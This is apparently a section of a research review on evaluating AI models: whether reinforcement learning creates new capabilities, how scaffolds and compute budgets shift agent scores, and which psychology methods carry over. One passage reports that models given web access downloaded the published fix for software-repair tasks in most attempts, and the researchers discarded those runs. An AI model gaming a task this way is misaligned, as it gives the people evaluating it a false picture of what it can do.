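The totals combine tasks with very different results. On a hard graph-colouring puzzle, the first ProRL model solved 96% of questions on the first attempt, compared with 12% for the starting model, but both reached 100% within 2,048 attempts. On a puzzle about counting animals' legs, training raised the first-attempt score from 4% to 28%, but with 1,024 attempts the starting model scored 40% and the ProRL model 30%. On three other kinds of puzzle, the ProRL model kept its lead up to the largest number of attempts that Wu and colleagues show. Training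 may have created new capabilities on those puzzles, though the starting model could still catch up with even more attempts.

Making more attempts per problem during training also helps a little. *BroRL* (2025) took a ProRL model that had stopped improving after 3,000 steps and raised the number of attempts from 16 to 512. If each attempt has a 0.001 probability of success, this raises the chance of at least one success from 1.6% to 40%. The average maths score rose from 61.69 to 62.85, compared with 62.02 when training continued with 16 attempts.

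### Why training loses solutions

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) explains how a model can learn new solutions while its pass@256, the chance that at least one of 256 attempts succeeds, falls. Trainers often sample eight attempts per problem. Even if only one succeeds, the estimated success rate is 1/8, which implies a pass@256 of almost 100%. Further training on that problem can barely raise its pass@256, but it keeps concentrating probability on a few ways of solving problems, and solutions to other problems may become too rare to find in 256 attempts.

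In one training run, most of the later training had little benefit. Between the fifth and the twentieth pass through the training problems, the average first-attempt score on two difficult tests rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. During training, the model became able to solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but it stopped solving a larger number of others. A fall in pass@256 therefore does not prove that the model learned nothing new.

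Chen and colleagues then put most of the training effort into problems on which all eight attempts had failed. These attempts gave no correct answers to reward, so training could only make the wrong answers less likely and thereby shift probability to other answers. On AIME 2025 this raised pass@256 from 53.3% to 63.3%, or three more problems out of 30. On three larger tests pass@256 rose by at most 0.4 points. The method largely prevents the losses, but these results are weak evidence that it extends what the model can solve. A model that solves a problem about 1% of the time can still fail 256 times in a row, so the original model may already have been able to solve some of the newly solved problems.

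### A puzzle the model had never solved

*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest case of fine-tuning creating a capability. Its programming puzzles are based on Manufactoria, an old web game about sorting robots, but the solutions must be written in a language invented for the study, so the model could not have seen any during pretraining. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small model that had already been post-trained, solved none of 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts at each. Given these 12,800 failures, its average success rate was very probably below 1 in 4,000.

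Ordinary reinforcement learning failed because no attempt ever earned a reward, so Sun and colleagues first gave partial credit for each test case that a program passed. With partial credit alone, the share of fully correct programs stayed below 0.01%, but the model got close enough to write one occasionally. They then rewarded only fully correct programs. The success rate stayed under 1% for about 450 more steps, then rose abruptly. By the end, the model solved all 100 test puzzles.

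With a budget of 128 attempts, this skill is far outside the starting model's accessible support. The result also fits Li and Liu's account of how training creates capability, since partial credit guided the model through steps it would not have completed by chance. The new skill was narrow, though. In a separate task, simulating bouncing balls, trained models handled harder versions and new combinations of familiar features but did poorly when a problem needed a different kind of idea.

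### Combining known skills

A model may have every skill that a problem requires and still almost never solve it, because a long solution fails if any step fails. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) calls this the multiplicative barrier. Suppose a problem takes 50 steps and the model gets each one right 80% of the time, independently of the others. Its chance of solving the whole problem in a single attempt is 0.8⁵⁰, or about 1 in 70,000. Even with 1,000 attempts, its chance of succeeding at least once is only 1.4%. If training raises the success rate per step to 99%, the chance of solving the problem in a single attempt rises to 61%.

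The same training can bring out an existing ability to do individual steps and create a new ability to solve whole problems. Before training, the model could already do each step, but it could not solve the problem with any ordinary amount of compute. Much of the disagreement over whether reinforcement learning teaches "new" skills depends on whether researchers measure individual steps or whole problems.

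Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, argue that combining old skills counts as learning a new one. They first taught a model functions that transform strings of letters, then used reinforcement learning to train it on combinations of those functions. The model learned to work out combinations it had not seen. *Composition-RL* (2026) applied a similar idea to ordinary maths by joining two problems so that the second needs the answer to the first, and then tested models on chains of three problems.

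| Model size, in billions of parameters | Trained on single problems | Trained on pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40.3% | 69.4% |
| 8 | 46.4% | 73.7% |
| 14 | 70.1% | 80.4% |
| 30 | 58.5% | 78.4% |

These figures are average scores, not pass@k, so they don't show whether the models could already have solved the chains with more attempts. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* offers better evidence because the researchers pretrained the model themselves and knew exactly what data it was trained on. After reinforcement learning, the model solved problems that the pretrained version rarely solved even with many more attempts.

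Training a model on separate skills is less likely to teach it to combine them. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models on pairs of maths skills in isolation. The models often scored above 69% on each skill, but they almost always failed when a problem required both, and they stayed near zero on most problems that called for a new strategy. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) also found that practice on separate skills may not be enough for combined tasks, although practice on combined tasks improves the separate skills too.

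Earlier training matters too. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) compared two ways of training a small Llama model for combined tasks. Supervised fine-tuning on the combined tasks gave 10.5% in the zero-shot test, while fine-tuning on the component skills followed by reinforcement learning gave 36.9%. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models learned to reason forwards from the given facts, backwards from the goal, or both ways. Reinforcement learning extended these skills to longer problems. But models that had learned only one direction levelled off at 50% to 60%, while those that had learned both improved further by choosing the better direction for each problem.

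These results make it unlikely that reinforcement learning only makes a model favour complete solutions it could already write. They also show how much reinforcement learning depends on the skills the base model already has. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review of the field, calls the debate unresolved and suggests that the outcome depends on how far the base model is from the task. Reinforcement learning makes a model more reliable where it already succeeds, and may add new behaviour near the limit of its abilities.

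### How little training is enough?

A large gain from a few examples also suggests that the model already had part of the skill, since it could hardly have learned all of it from so little training. In the equal-preparation experiments, for instance, one worked example and practice on questions without answers greatly raised a base model's maths score. In reinforcement learning, a right-or-wrong grade carries at most one bit of information, so a few hundred grades carry too little to teach a model algebra from scratch.

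Much of the early gain from training may come only from changes in how the model presents its answers. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* attributes most of the effect of short training to formatting and reports a smaller improvement in reasoning after longer training. Maths tests often require the final answer in a marked box. When Chen and colleagues accepted a correct answer in any box in the response, the base model's scores rose on every test without any training. But formatting does not explain all of the early gain, because in Wen and colleagues' experiment, sound solutions to AIME problems also became more common within the first 20 training steps.

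Sun and colleagues' model needed far more training to learn the robot puzzles. It made about 350,000 graded attempts (450 steps of 768 attempts each) before its sudden improvement. This contrast is suggestive, but the amount of training is not a reliable test by itself. A poor method may need a lot of data to bring out a skill the model already has, and a short fine-tuning run may supply one missing fact that makes a dangerous procedure work. An evaluator also has to check what the training data contained.

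### Tuned models on unfamiliar tasks

If tuning has improved a general skill, the gain should carry over to tasks that differ from the training data, just as S.F.'s practice with digits would have helped him remember letters if it had improved his general memory. Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026), in *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, compared base models with versions tuned to follow instructions, allowing 20 attempts per question. On MedCalc, a test of clinical calculations, the base version of Kimi-K2 scored 76.2% and the tuned version 70.1%. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the tuned version scored higher, with 65.8% against 63.0% for the base version.

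Munjal and colleagues' sampling method may have favoured the base models. They made each of a base model's attempts start with a different token, which encourages varied solutions, but sampled freely from the tuned models, which may have led to repeated solutions. The results also depended on the prompt. On a school maths test, the tuned version of Llama3-70B scored about 33 points below its base model without worked examples in the prompt, but only 4 points below with eight examples.

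Even the choice of marking software can change the result. On Math-500, a set of competition problems, the base version of Qwen3-14B scored 10.8 points higher than the tuned version when marked by one program, but only 0.8 points higher when marked by another. Munjal and colleagues also report that the tuned Kimi-K2 scored 94.2% on Math-500 and 76.3% on altered versions of the same problems. Memorised methods may explain part of that drop, but the alterations also make the problems harder, so only a comparison with the base model's drop could show whether tuning caused it.

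These results show that a tuned model is not always the more capable one. They are less useful for estimating how much capability tuning removes, because differences in sampling, prompts and marking shift scores by as much as many of the gaps between the models.

### Forgetting

An average score can hide losses, because a model that forgets one fact and learns another ends up with the same total. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert et al., 2026) therefore compares individual answers before and after post-training for nearly 30 pairs of models. It counts a question as forgotten if the model answered it correctly before post-training and wrongly afterwards.

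Lucky guesses can imitate forgetting on multiple-choice tests, so Harmon and colleagues subtracted the number they would expect by chance:

chance forgetting = (1 − accuracy before) / (options − 1) × (1 − accuracy after)

The first factor estimates the share of questions the model got right by luck before training, and the second is the share it got wrong afterwards. If a model scores 60% both times on a test with four options per question, the formula gives 0.4/3 × 0.4, so about 5% of the questions would seem forgotten even if the model's knowledge had not changed.

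After this correction, training base models to reason brought moderate to large gains in mathematics and logic. The models generally forgot little, but they forgot a moderate amount of general knowledge and more about culture. Harmon and colleagues call forgetting moderate when it affects 10% to 20% of questions. With ordinary instruction tuning, larger models forgot less.

Apparent forgetting after fine-tuning is as ambiguous as improvement. One maths model seemed to forget a great deal in every subject, but its individual answers often ignored the instructions and were sometimes random text in several languages. Some models specialised for programming answered factual questions with computer code, and a few worked examples in the prompt reduced the problem. The knowledge may still have been there but harder to bring out. Losses in pass@k are ambiguous too, because a solution that a model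 no longer finds in 1,000 attempts may turn up in 10,000.

### Stating the budget

Whether training created a capability or brought one out therefore depends on how many attempts the starting model is allowed. An evaluator who answers the question has to state that number, along with the starting model, the prompt and sampling settings, the grading method, and the training. For the robot puzzles, the statement could read: "With 128 attempts per puzzle, graded by running each program, Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of 100 puzzles. After staged reinforcement learning on 742 similar puzzles, it solved all of them." It is then accurate to say that training created the capability as measured with 128 attempts, but readers can see that it remains unknown whether the starting model could solve any of the puzzles with more.

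An evaluator who sees no successes on a problem should report an upper limit on the success rate instead of zero. After n independent failures, the rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. A model that fails 1,000 times in a row may still have a success rate of 1 in 400, and training could make those successes common.

The statement should also include the score that guessing would get in the same number of attempts. Wu and colleagues report that the starting model solved 93.3% of the AIME 2024 problems within 8,192 attempts and that the first ProRL model solved 83.3%. Uniform random guessing would solve more than 99.9%. Neither model's score is much evidence of mathematical ability unless someone has checked the reasoning.

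*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends reporting which problems the base model solved but the trained model did not. Listing these alongside the problems gained can reveal large changes in what the model can do that a single score for each model would miss, because gains and losses can cancel out in the total.

The right number of attempts depends on how easily a user can recognise a correct answer. Someone who wants a working program can run 1,000 candidates and keep the one that passes the tests, so a success rate of 0.1% is already usable for them. Someone who needs a laboratory procedure and can test only three candidates has less than a 1% chance of success with the same model. Training that raises the success rate to 96% makes the capability usable for that second person, even if the base model could already produce the answer.

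## How much of a score comes from the scaffold?

The scaffold can also change a model's score a great deal, as the ARC-AGI-3 results showed. Changing the scaffold has moved a model's score by 30 points or more in some comparisons and made almost no difference in others. Many of the largest gaps seem to involve a scaffold that works badly with a particular model. Well-developed scaffolds usually produce scores within a few points of one another.

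### What a scaffold does during a task

Suppose someone asks an agent, which is a model running in a scaffold, to fix a bug in a program. The scaffold sends the model the request, some general instructions and a description of the tools it may use, such as a command line or a web search. The model cannot run anything itself, so it writes some reasoning and a command, such as one to list the program's files. The scaffold runs the command, adds the output to the conversation and calls the model again. This repeats, sometimes for more than a hundred steps, until the model submits an answer or reaches a limit on time, steps or tokens.

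The model rereads the conversation at every step, and the conversation eventually becomes too long for it to read. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) compares three programming scaffolds that handle this differently. Claude Code and OpenCode replace old material with a summary, while mini-SWE-agent keeps everything, so an attempt ends when the conversation no longer fits. That scaffold also gives the model only one tool, a command line, and about 800 tokens of instructions, compared with 16,600 in Claude Code.

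Many scaffolds also check the model's work, either by running tests or by calling the model again as a reviewer. If the check fails, the model revises its answer or starts again.

The simplest common design is a single loop, usually called ReAct, in which the model reasons, acts, reads the result and repeats. In another design, one call to the model writes a plan without using tools, and a fresh call receives the plan and carries it out.

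Other designs use several agents, which are often the same model with different instructions. In a debate, for instance, the agents answer separately, then read and criticise one another's answers. Triframe, a scaffold from the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, assigns roles at every step. According to METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), an adviser suggests a strategy, several actors propose actions, and several raters compare them. The scaffold then carries out only the highest-rated action.

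### METR's 2024 study

In March 2024, METR published an early attempt to compare the effects of post-training and scaffolding. It tested versions of GPT-4 on 195 tasks in programming, cybersecurity, research and question answering, with up to 500,000 tokens per task. In METR's simplest scaffold, the base model succeeded on about 5% of the tasks and OpenAI's June 2023 version on about 30%. Before rounding, OpenAI's post-training added 26 percentage points, about as much as METR's best agent gained from replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4.

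METR then kept the June 2023 model and improved the agent around it, changing the message format and adding tools for editing files, browsing and structured reasoning. In the final version, the model proposed eight actions at each step, and a second copy, fine-tuned on 8,947 human ratings, chose among them. Success rose another 8 points, to 38%, but the gain was not statistically significant. Each score had a margin of error of about 6 points. If those errors were independent, the true gain could be anywhere from about zero to 16 points, so the study does not show that scaffolds have little effect.

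The 26 points may overstate the gain from post-training, because METR spent only a day or two on the base model's prompt. The 8 points reflect more than the scaffold, since the final agent also included a fine-tuned model and used about twice as many tokens per step. METR also tried two publicly available scaffolds, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct. Both did noticeably worse than METR's own simplest scaffold, so at the time a poor scaffold could apparently lower a score more easily than an elaborate one could raise it.

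### Three scaffolds on GAIA

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compares scaffolds on GAIA, a set of general assistant tasks that involve searching the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. Starace published the hypotheses and methods before collecting the data. Five models attempted 53 questions from Level 1, the easiest, and 86 from Level 2, three times each. They did so in ReAct, in a planner with an executor, and in a three-role design where a planner suggests steps, an actor carries them out, and a rater accepts the answer or sends it back.

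A software fault cut short some attempts by Anthropic's Claude models. Without those attempts, the Level 2 scores were:

| Model | ReAct | Three roles | Planner and executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 51% | 24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 74% | 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 84% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69% | 75% | 86% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 78% | 82% |

The largest gap was 28 points, for Opus 4.7. In the three-role design, 43 of its 258 attempts hit the fault. The gap is 14 points if those attempts all count as wrong, 31 if they would all have succeeded, and 28 if they would have gone about as well as the others. That last assumption may be too generous, because the fault occurred after the scaffold had removed old material from the conversation, which happens in long attempts, and these may tend to be on harder questions.

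The ReAct scaffold also had different tools, giving the models a web browser to operate instead of a search tool, and no text editor. The other two scaffolds shared the same tools, so comparing them isolates the effect of how the scaffold organises the work. Their scores differed by 26 points for Haiku and 11 for Gemini, but only about 1 for Opus. Much of the 28-point gap for Opus may therefore come from the tools. That gap is still a scaffold effect, but it is weak evidence that several agents work better than one.

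Starace mainly predicted that more capable models would depend less on the scaffold. Within the Claude family, the gap between the best and worst scaffold shrank at Level 1, from 25 points for Haiku to 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus, but showed no such trend at Level 2, where the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points. Starace also predicted that the three-role design would beat ReAct at Level 2, which clearly held only for the Claude models. A third prediction was that the planner and executor would do best on questions with attached documents. Only one of ten tests supported this, and that result disappeared when Starace excluded the faulty attempts. There were only sixteen such questions, so this was a weak test of the prediction.

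Starace concludes that the effect of the scaffold need not shrink as models improve. The results support this cautious claim, but they compare larger and smaller models from one family, not successive generations. All five models also ran with reasoning switched off, and a scaffold that makes a model write a plan may help more when the model can't reason before acting. In Liu and Han's tests, switching off reasoning lowered one Qwen model's score by 11 points in mini-SWE-agent but slightly raised its scores in Claude Code and OpenCode, though on only 45 tasks.

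The answer can also depend on how a test counts success. *Harness-Bench* (2026) ran a range of models in seven scaffolds and correlated each model's average score with how much its results varied between scaffolds. The correlation was −0.73 on a lenient measure of success, meaning stronger models tended to vary less, but +0.16 when only tasks with full credit counted. A ceiling effect on the lenient measure may explain the difference.

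### Leaderboard data on 18 models

*Just a Wrapper?*, by Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, analyses public results for 18 models from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. The leaderboard records accuracy and cost, and typically runs each model in a scaffold meant for the benchmark and in a general one, where the model takes every action by writing Python code.

They first converted each accuracy p to

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

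On this scale, a rise from 94% to 95% counts about five times as much as one from 50% to 51%, because small gains are harder near the top. They then predicted the converted scores from the benchmark and the logarithm of the cost, which explained about 52% of the variance, adjusted for the number of predictors. Next they added either a term for each model or a term for each scaffold, and the scaffold terms improved the prediction more.

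This does not mean that the scaffold generally matters more than the model. The calculation compares results at a given cost, and more capable models usually cost more per token, so holding cost fixed probably removes some of the differences between models. Most of the scaffolds also appear on only one benchmark, and many of their effects were measured against the same general scaffold. If that scaffold suits some models badly, the alternatives look better than they would against a stronger baseline. Gundlach and colleagues call the work a first pass, and Claude Opus carried out the analysis under their direction.

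Some of the differences are still large. In the strongest cases, switching from the general scaffold to a specialised one gave the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the cost. On GAIA, only about 58% of model pairs ranked in the same order under the general scaffold and a specialised one, compared with the 50% expected by chance. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites results from the same leaderboard on a small set of programming tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in the SWE-Agent scaffold and 34% in the general one, and GPT-5 scored 46% and 12%.

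In a larger experiment, however, scores varied more between models than between scaffolds. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on 6,627 tasks from 54 benchmarks. They ran each model in both a shared scaffold and its developer's own. After they adjusted for each benchmark's difficulty, the gap between best and worst was 45 points for models and 9 points for scaffolds.

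The two results are compatible. Shi and colleagues included very small models such as GPT-5 nano, which widened the gap between models, and they did not hold cost constant. As in the studies of practice, the share of variance explained depends on the sample, so neither result would hold for a different set of models and scaffolds.

### Well-developed scaffolds compared

Companies put a great deal of work into their own programming scaffolds, but when METR tested two of them in February 2026, it found no significant advantage over plainer ones. METR compared time horizons, meaning the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Opus 4.5 did about equally well in Anthropic's Claude Code and METR's ReAct, with Claude Code ahead in 50.7% of repeated resamples of the data. For GPT-5, OpenAI's Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5% of the resamples, but that difference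 was not significant either.

The company scaffolds may have been at a disadvantage, because people mostly use them interactively and METR's tasks involve no user. For example, GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended its work by offering further help. METR expects that small prompt changes could moderately improve both scaffolds.

Liu and Han ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, then repeated many of the runs unchanged. Most comparisons lack this control, even though a model can pass a task once and fail it the next time in the same scaffold. On 45 hard tasks that involve repairing real software, changing the scaffold typically changed the outcome of 13% of the tasks, the same share as rerunning the same scaffold. Changing the model changed the outcome of 26% of the tasks.

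They also ran four of the models on a larger set of 445 easier tasks. In eight of the twelve pairwise comparisons between scaffolds, the data ruled out a difference of more than 5 points. With one DeepSeek model, all three scaffolds scored within 0.2 points of one another in the first run. In the second, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by a statistically significant 3.4 points, which would have been reported as a scaffold effect if that had been the only run.

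A few combinations of model and scaffold did show real effects. Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two scaffolds, probably because OpenCode, unlike Claude Code, does not prompt a model to continue when a response reaches the length limit. Small details like this may explain some of the large gaps elsewhere. Liu and Han cite a study in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one.

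Tools can also raise scores by letting models look up the answer. When Liu and Han allowed web access in early runs, the DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published fix in 71% of attempts. Liu and Han discarded those runs and blocked internet access.

Scaffolds may have mattered more for earlier models. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares the best available scaffold with a simple ReAct loop on software repair. In late 2024 the better scaffold raised the success rate by almost 40%, but by late 2025 the gap showed signs of closing. AISI could not tell whether scaffolds had become less important, the test had become too easy, or scaffold builders had not yet caught up with the newest models.

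### Extra attempts and tokens

An elaborate scaffold often calls the model more times than a simple one, and extra calls can raise a score regardless of the scaffold's design. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) reports that raising the token limit from 1 million to 10 million improved performance on software tasks by about 25%. In cybersecurity, the most recent models had an 80% success rate on tasks of roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones.

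Repeated submissions have a similar effect. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models the same ReAct-style scaffold and let them submit up to 999 answers per attempt. This improved scores on all five main benchmarks. In one condition they also told the model whether each answer was correct, which helped most on difficult academic questions and software repair. A scaffold that retries until the official grader accepts an answer therefore has an advantage over one that gets no feedback on its answers, even if both use the same number of tokens.

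The comparison is clearest for systems of several agents, which researchers often compare with a single answer from one model. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, splits the apparent gain into two parts:

debate − single answer = (debate − vote) + (vote − single answer)

In one set of experiments, single answers were correct 67.0% of the time. A simple vote, which takes the most common answer from five agents before they communicate, raised accuracy by nearly 8 points to 74.7%. After the agents debated, accuracy fell to 71.5%. Comparing debate only with single answers would therefore suggest that debate adds 4.5 points, even though the discussion lowered accuracy by about 3 points.

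The vote also used fewer tokens, since it stopped before the agents read one another's answers. With five agents, two rounds, and prompts as long as the answers, a debate makes 10 calls to the model but uses as many tokens as 20 independent answers, because the agents also read one another's answers. Across nine published studies, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found 123 cases in which a multi-agent system beat a single answer and a result from repeated sampling was also available. In 53 of them, the multi-agent system did no better than repeated sampling.

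Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave a single agent and several multi-agent designs the same budget of reasoning tokens. On questions that require linking several facts, the single agent generally matched or beat the multi-agent systems, except when the budget was too small for useful reasoning. They argue that a message between agents cannot contain more information about the answer than the full material the agent used to write it. This assumes that a single agent uses all of that material well. It may not when the material is long or confusing, and then dividing the work could help. Equal budgets are also hard to enforce on closed models. They found that Gemini's visible reasoning often stopped well short of the requested budget.

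Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proposes a rule that does not require systems to use exactly equal resources. If a system without communication does as well as the multi-agent system while using fewer resources, the extra resources used for communication were not justified. An evaluator can conclude that communication helps only if the multi-agent system beats an alternative that used at least as many resources. The evaluator has to choose in advance which resources to compare, because two systems with equal token counts can still differ in price, running time or use of outside tools.

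Some scaffold effects remain after this kind of check. In the GAIA comparison, ReAct wrote more than the other two scaffolds and made the most tool calls, so extra output cannot explain why it did worse at Level 2. AISI spent two weeks improving a scaffold for cybersecurity tasks and raised a model's success rate by nearly 10 percentage points with the same limit of 2.5 million tokens. The improved scaffold reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens the older one needed.

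AISI nevertheless keeps a simple scaffold and the 2.5-million-token limit to track progress in cybersecurity. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (AISI, 2026) acknowledges that this setup understates what current models can do. AISI keeps it because a fixed setup makes old and new models comparable, and because without the limit the newest models succeed so often that AISI could no longer calculate their time horizons.

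### Models trained inside their own scaffolds

All these comparisons treat the model and the scaffold as separate parts, but developers can now train a model with reinforcement learning inside the scaffold they sell with it. The model adapts to the scaffold's tools and ways of handling memory, while the developer adjusts the scaffold to suit the model. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why Claude models did so well in Claude Code on one leaderboard test, though they say they cannot establish this from their data.

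Fine-tuning a model on records from one scaffold creates a form of task familiarity, because the model practises with the tools as well as the kind of question. Liu and Han cite an experiment in which models trained this way lost up to 29 points when moved to another scaffold, while base models varied far less. A large drop after a change of scaffold may therefore reflect a lack of practice with the new tools rather than a worse scaffold.

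Current frontier models seem to cope better with unfamiliar scaffolds. In Liu and Han's tests, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 or 37 of the 45 hard tasks in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. On the larger set, Claude Code led by about 2 points. Anthropic may have trained the model in several scaffolds, or general skill with tools may carry over from one scaffold to another, but an outsider can't tell which without knowing how Anthropic trained it.

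*MedicalHarness* (2026) measures the interaction between model and scaffold separately from the average effect of each and from the variation between repeated runs. But measuring the interaction, even well, does not show what causes it. To find out how much of a gain comes from the scaffold's design and how much from training in it, researchers would need to train copies of the same model in different scaffolds, then test each copy in every scaffold. Only the developer could run that experiment on a closed frontier model.

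## Can the methods used on people be applied to AI models?

Developers can copy a model and train each copy differently, which psychologists can't do with people, so methods that rely on controlled training tend to work better on models. Methods that compare existing individuals tend to work worse on models, because there are few frontier models, many of them are related, and each developer chooses the pretraining, post-training and scaffold together.

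### Splitting the differences between scores

Researchers on expertise use regression to split differences in skill among people into parts that go with practice, ability or both. The closest AI counterpart splits the differences between entries on a public leaderboard. Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, analysed 166 entries for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks, with this equation:

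log-odds of success = model + scaffold + pair − difficulty of the task

The pair term is how much better or worse a particular model does in a particular scaffold than the two separate terms predict.

Across all entries, models accounted for 53% of the variance in ability, scaffolds for 38% and specific model-scaffold pairs for 9%. But 93 of the 111 models appeared in only one scaffold, so their effects could not be separated from the scaffolds' using the data alone, and the split depended largely on the method's built-in assumptions. Bulut then kept only the 35 entries in which every model had run in at least two scaffolds and every scaffold with at least two models. In this subset, the shares were 81%, 14% and 5%, though with ten models and ten scaffolds the interval for the scaffolds' share ran from 2% to 39%. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks whose leaderboard has more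 overlap between models and scaffolds, the shares were 88%, 8% and 4%.

The 38% is therefore probably too high. Bulut notes that even the better estimates are not causal, because teams choose the model and scaffold together. These estimates also treat each released model as a single unit, so they cannot separate the effects of pretraining and post-training. Separating them would require a leaderboard that includes the same base model with several kinds of tuning, and the same tuning on several base models.

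The result also depends on how researchers set up the equation. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) describes this kind of split as "not uniquely determined" and compares eight versions of the equation, choosing the one that predicted best. Choosing by predictive accuracy is sensible, but an equation can predict scores well and still assign the credit wrongly.

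Researchers studying people had trouble attributing the variance that practice and ability share, and the problem is probably worse for models. A company that can afford a large pretraining run can usually also afford extensive post-training, so strong base models and heavy tuning tend to go together, just as able children may practise more. If every strong base model were heavily tuned and every weak one lightly tuned, regression could not separate the effects of base capability and tuning.

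Models are also not an independent sample. Thirty violinists are thirty separate people, but many models descend from the same base model or learned from much the same text. Their ancestry is so visible that a method called PhyloLM can infer it from their outputs. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) finds that models that generate text in similar ways are more likely to fail together. A standard formula gives a rough idea of what such relatedness costs:

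effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

If n models come in families of m, and ρ is the correlation between scores within a family, the effective number of independent models is n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ). With 60 models in six families of ten and a correlation of 0.5, that is 60 / 5.5, or about 11. Treating the 60 models as independent will make a study's results look far more certain than they are.

### Copies instead of twins

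Researchers can copy a model's weights, train one copy and leave the other alone. This is a cleaner control than comparing identical twins, who have already had different experiences and chosen how much to practise. Researchers can also repeat the training on fresh copies with the data in a different order, to see how much of the result was due to chance.

Testing a model leaves its weights unchanged, so the same model can take a test many times without practice effects. But people learn from the test itself. *Defining intelligence* (Gignac and Szodorai, 2024) describes an experiment in which people took a 36-question reasoning test three times. On average, they answered about two more questions correctly on each repeat.

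Yue and colleagues' comparison of models before and after reinforcement learning was effectively a twin study of this kind. It measured the effect of reinforcement learning on a given base model, but not the effect of pretraining, since both copies had the same pretraining. Measuring the effect of pretraining requires different base models with the same tuning. Zeng, Hui and colleagues did this with 50 versions of a small model, but pretraining a frontier model 50 times would cost far too much, and results from small models may not hold for large ones.

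### Pretraining is training too

Copied models have no real counterpart to genes. Before pretraining, a network has random weights and produces meaningless text, so it has no untrained ability to measure. Anything the human methods would treat as a model's ability is already a product of training. Separating the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning is therefore more like separating a general education from coaching for one exam than separating talent from practice. This is easier because the developer has records of both training stages.

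The boundary between pretraining and post-training is blurred because many developers add a stage called mid-training. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) defines it as any phase between the two, typically with more code, mathematics and instruction-style text mixed into general data. *OctoThinker* (2025) lists preparing for post-training among the aims of mid-training. Both papers note that the field has no agreed definition of the term.

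The measured effect of tuning depends on which version of the model the developer calls the base model. Suppose a base model scores 10% on a test and 30% after tuning. The developer then moves some of the tuning data into mid-training and calls the result the base model, which now scores 25%. Tuning seems to add 5 points instead of 20, although the finished model is as good as before. Evaluators should therefore ask for checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training, and for a description of the data used up to each one.

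### Equal training

Train-before-test, like the Berlin memory experiments, assumes that the same training material suits every learner. Zhang and colleagues tried three step sizes for each model and kept the one that gave the best results on separate validation questions. Baltes and Kliegl similarly adjusted the pace for each person. Equal training here means the same material, with some adjustment for each learner.

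Researchers can test this assumption more thoroughly with models than with people, because they can train fresh copies of the same model in different ways, while a person who has learned the method of loci cannot become a beginner again. But equal training does not erase the effects of earlier training in either models or people, so it is better at reducing differences in task familiarity than at measuring what pretraining contributed.

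### Transfer tests

Testing a model in a new format or on a new kind of problem is the AI counterpart of switching S.F. from digits to letters. A psychologist can usually find out whether someone has practised a task, but an evaluator can't search the trillions of words in a closed model's training data. A good score on a supposedly new task may therefore reflect earlier exposure. Sun and colleagues avoided this problem by inventing a programming language for their puzzles.

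Transfer is also harder to interpret in models, because a gain may carry over to a new task through a shared format. Gignac and Szodorai cite an experiment in which people who practised memorising digits on a screen did not improve even at recalling digits they heard. Models tuned on one set of multiple-choice questions, however, did better on quite different multiple-choice tests. The task used to test transfer should therefore differ from the tuning task in format as well as content.

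Transfer tests also need two tasks that are about equally hard without training, and tasks that match for people, as digits and letters do, may not match for a model. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) argues more broadly that psychologists calibrate their tests on a defined human population, and that the scores may lose their meaning outside it. This is a strong reason not to give a model an IQ score, but a weaker objection to borrowing the design of a human experiment, because comparing two copies of one model requires no human norms. Evaluators can also match the difficulty of two tasks by trying both on a range of models with no special training on either.

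### Levels of support

Baltes's three levels of performance carry over to models with little change.

| Level | In a person | In a model |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline performance | No help | Direct evaluation |
| Baseline reserve capacity | Best use of existing resources | Better prompts and scaffolds or more attempts, with the same weights |
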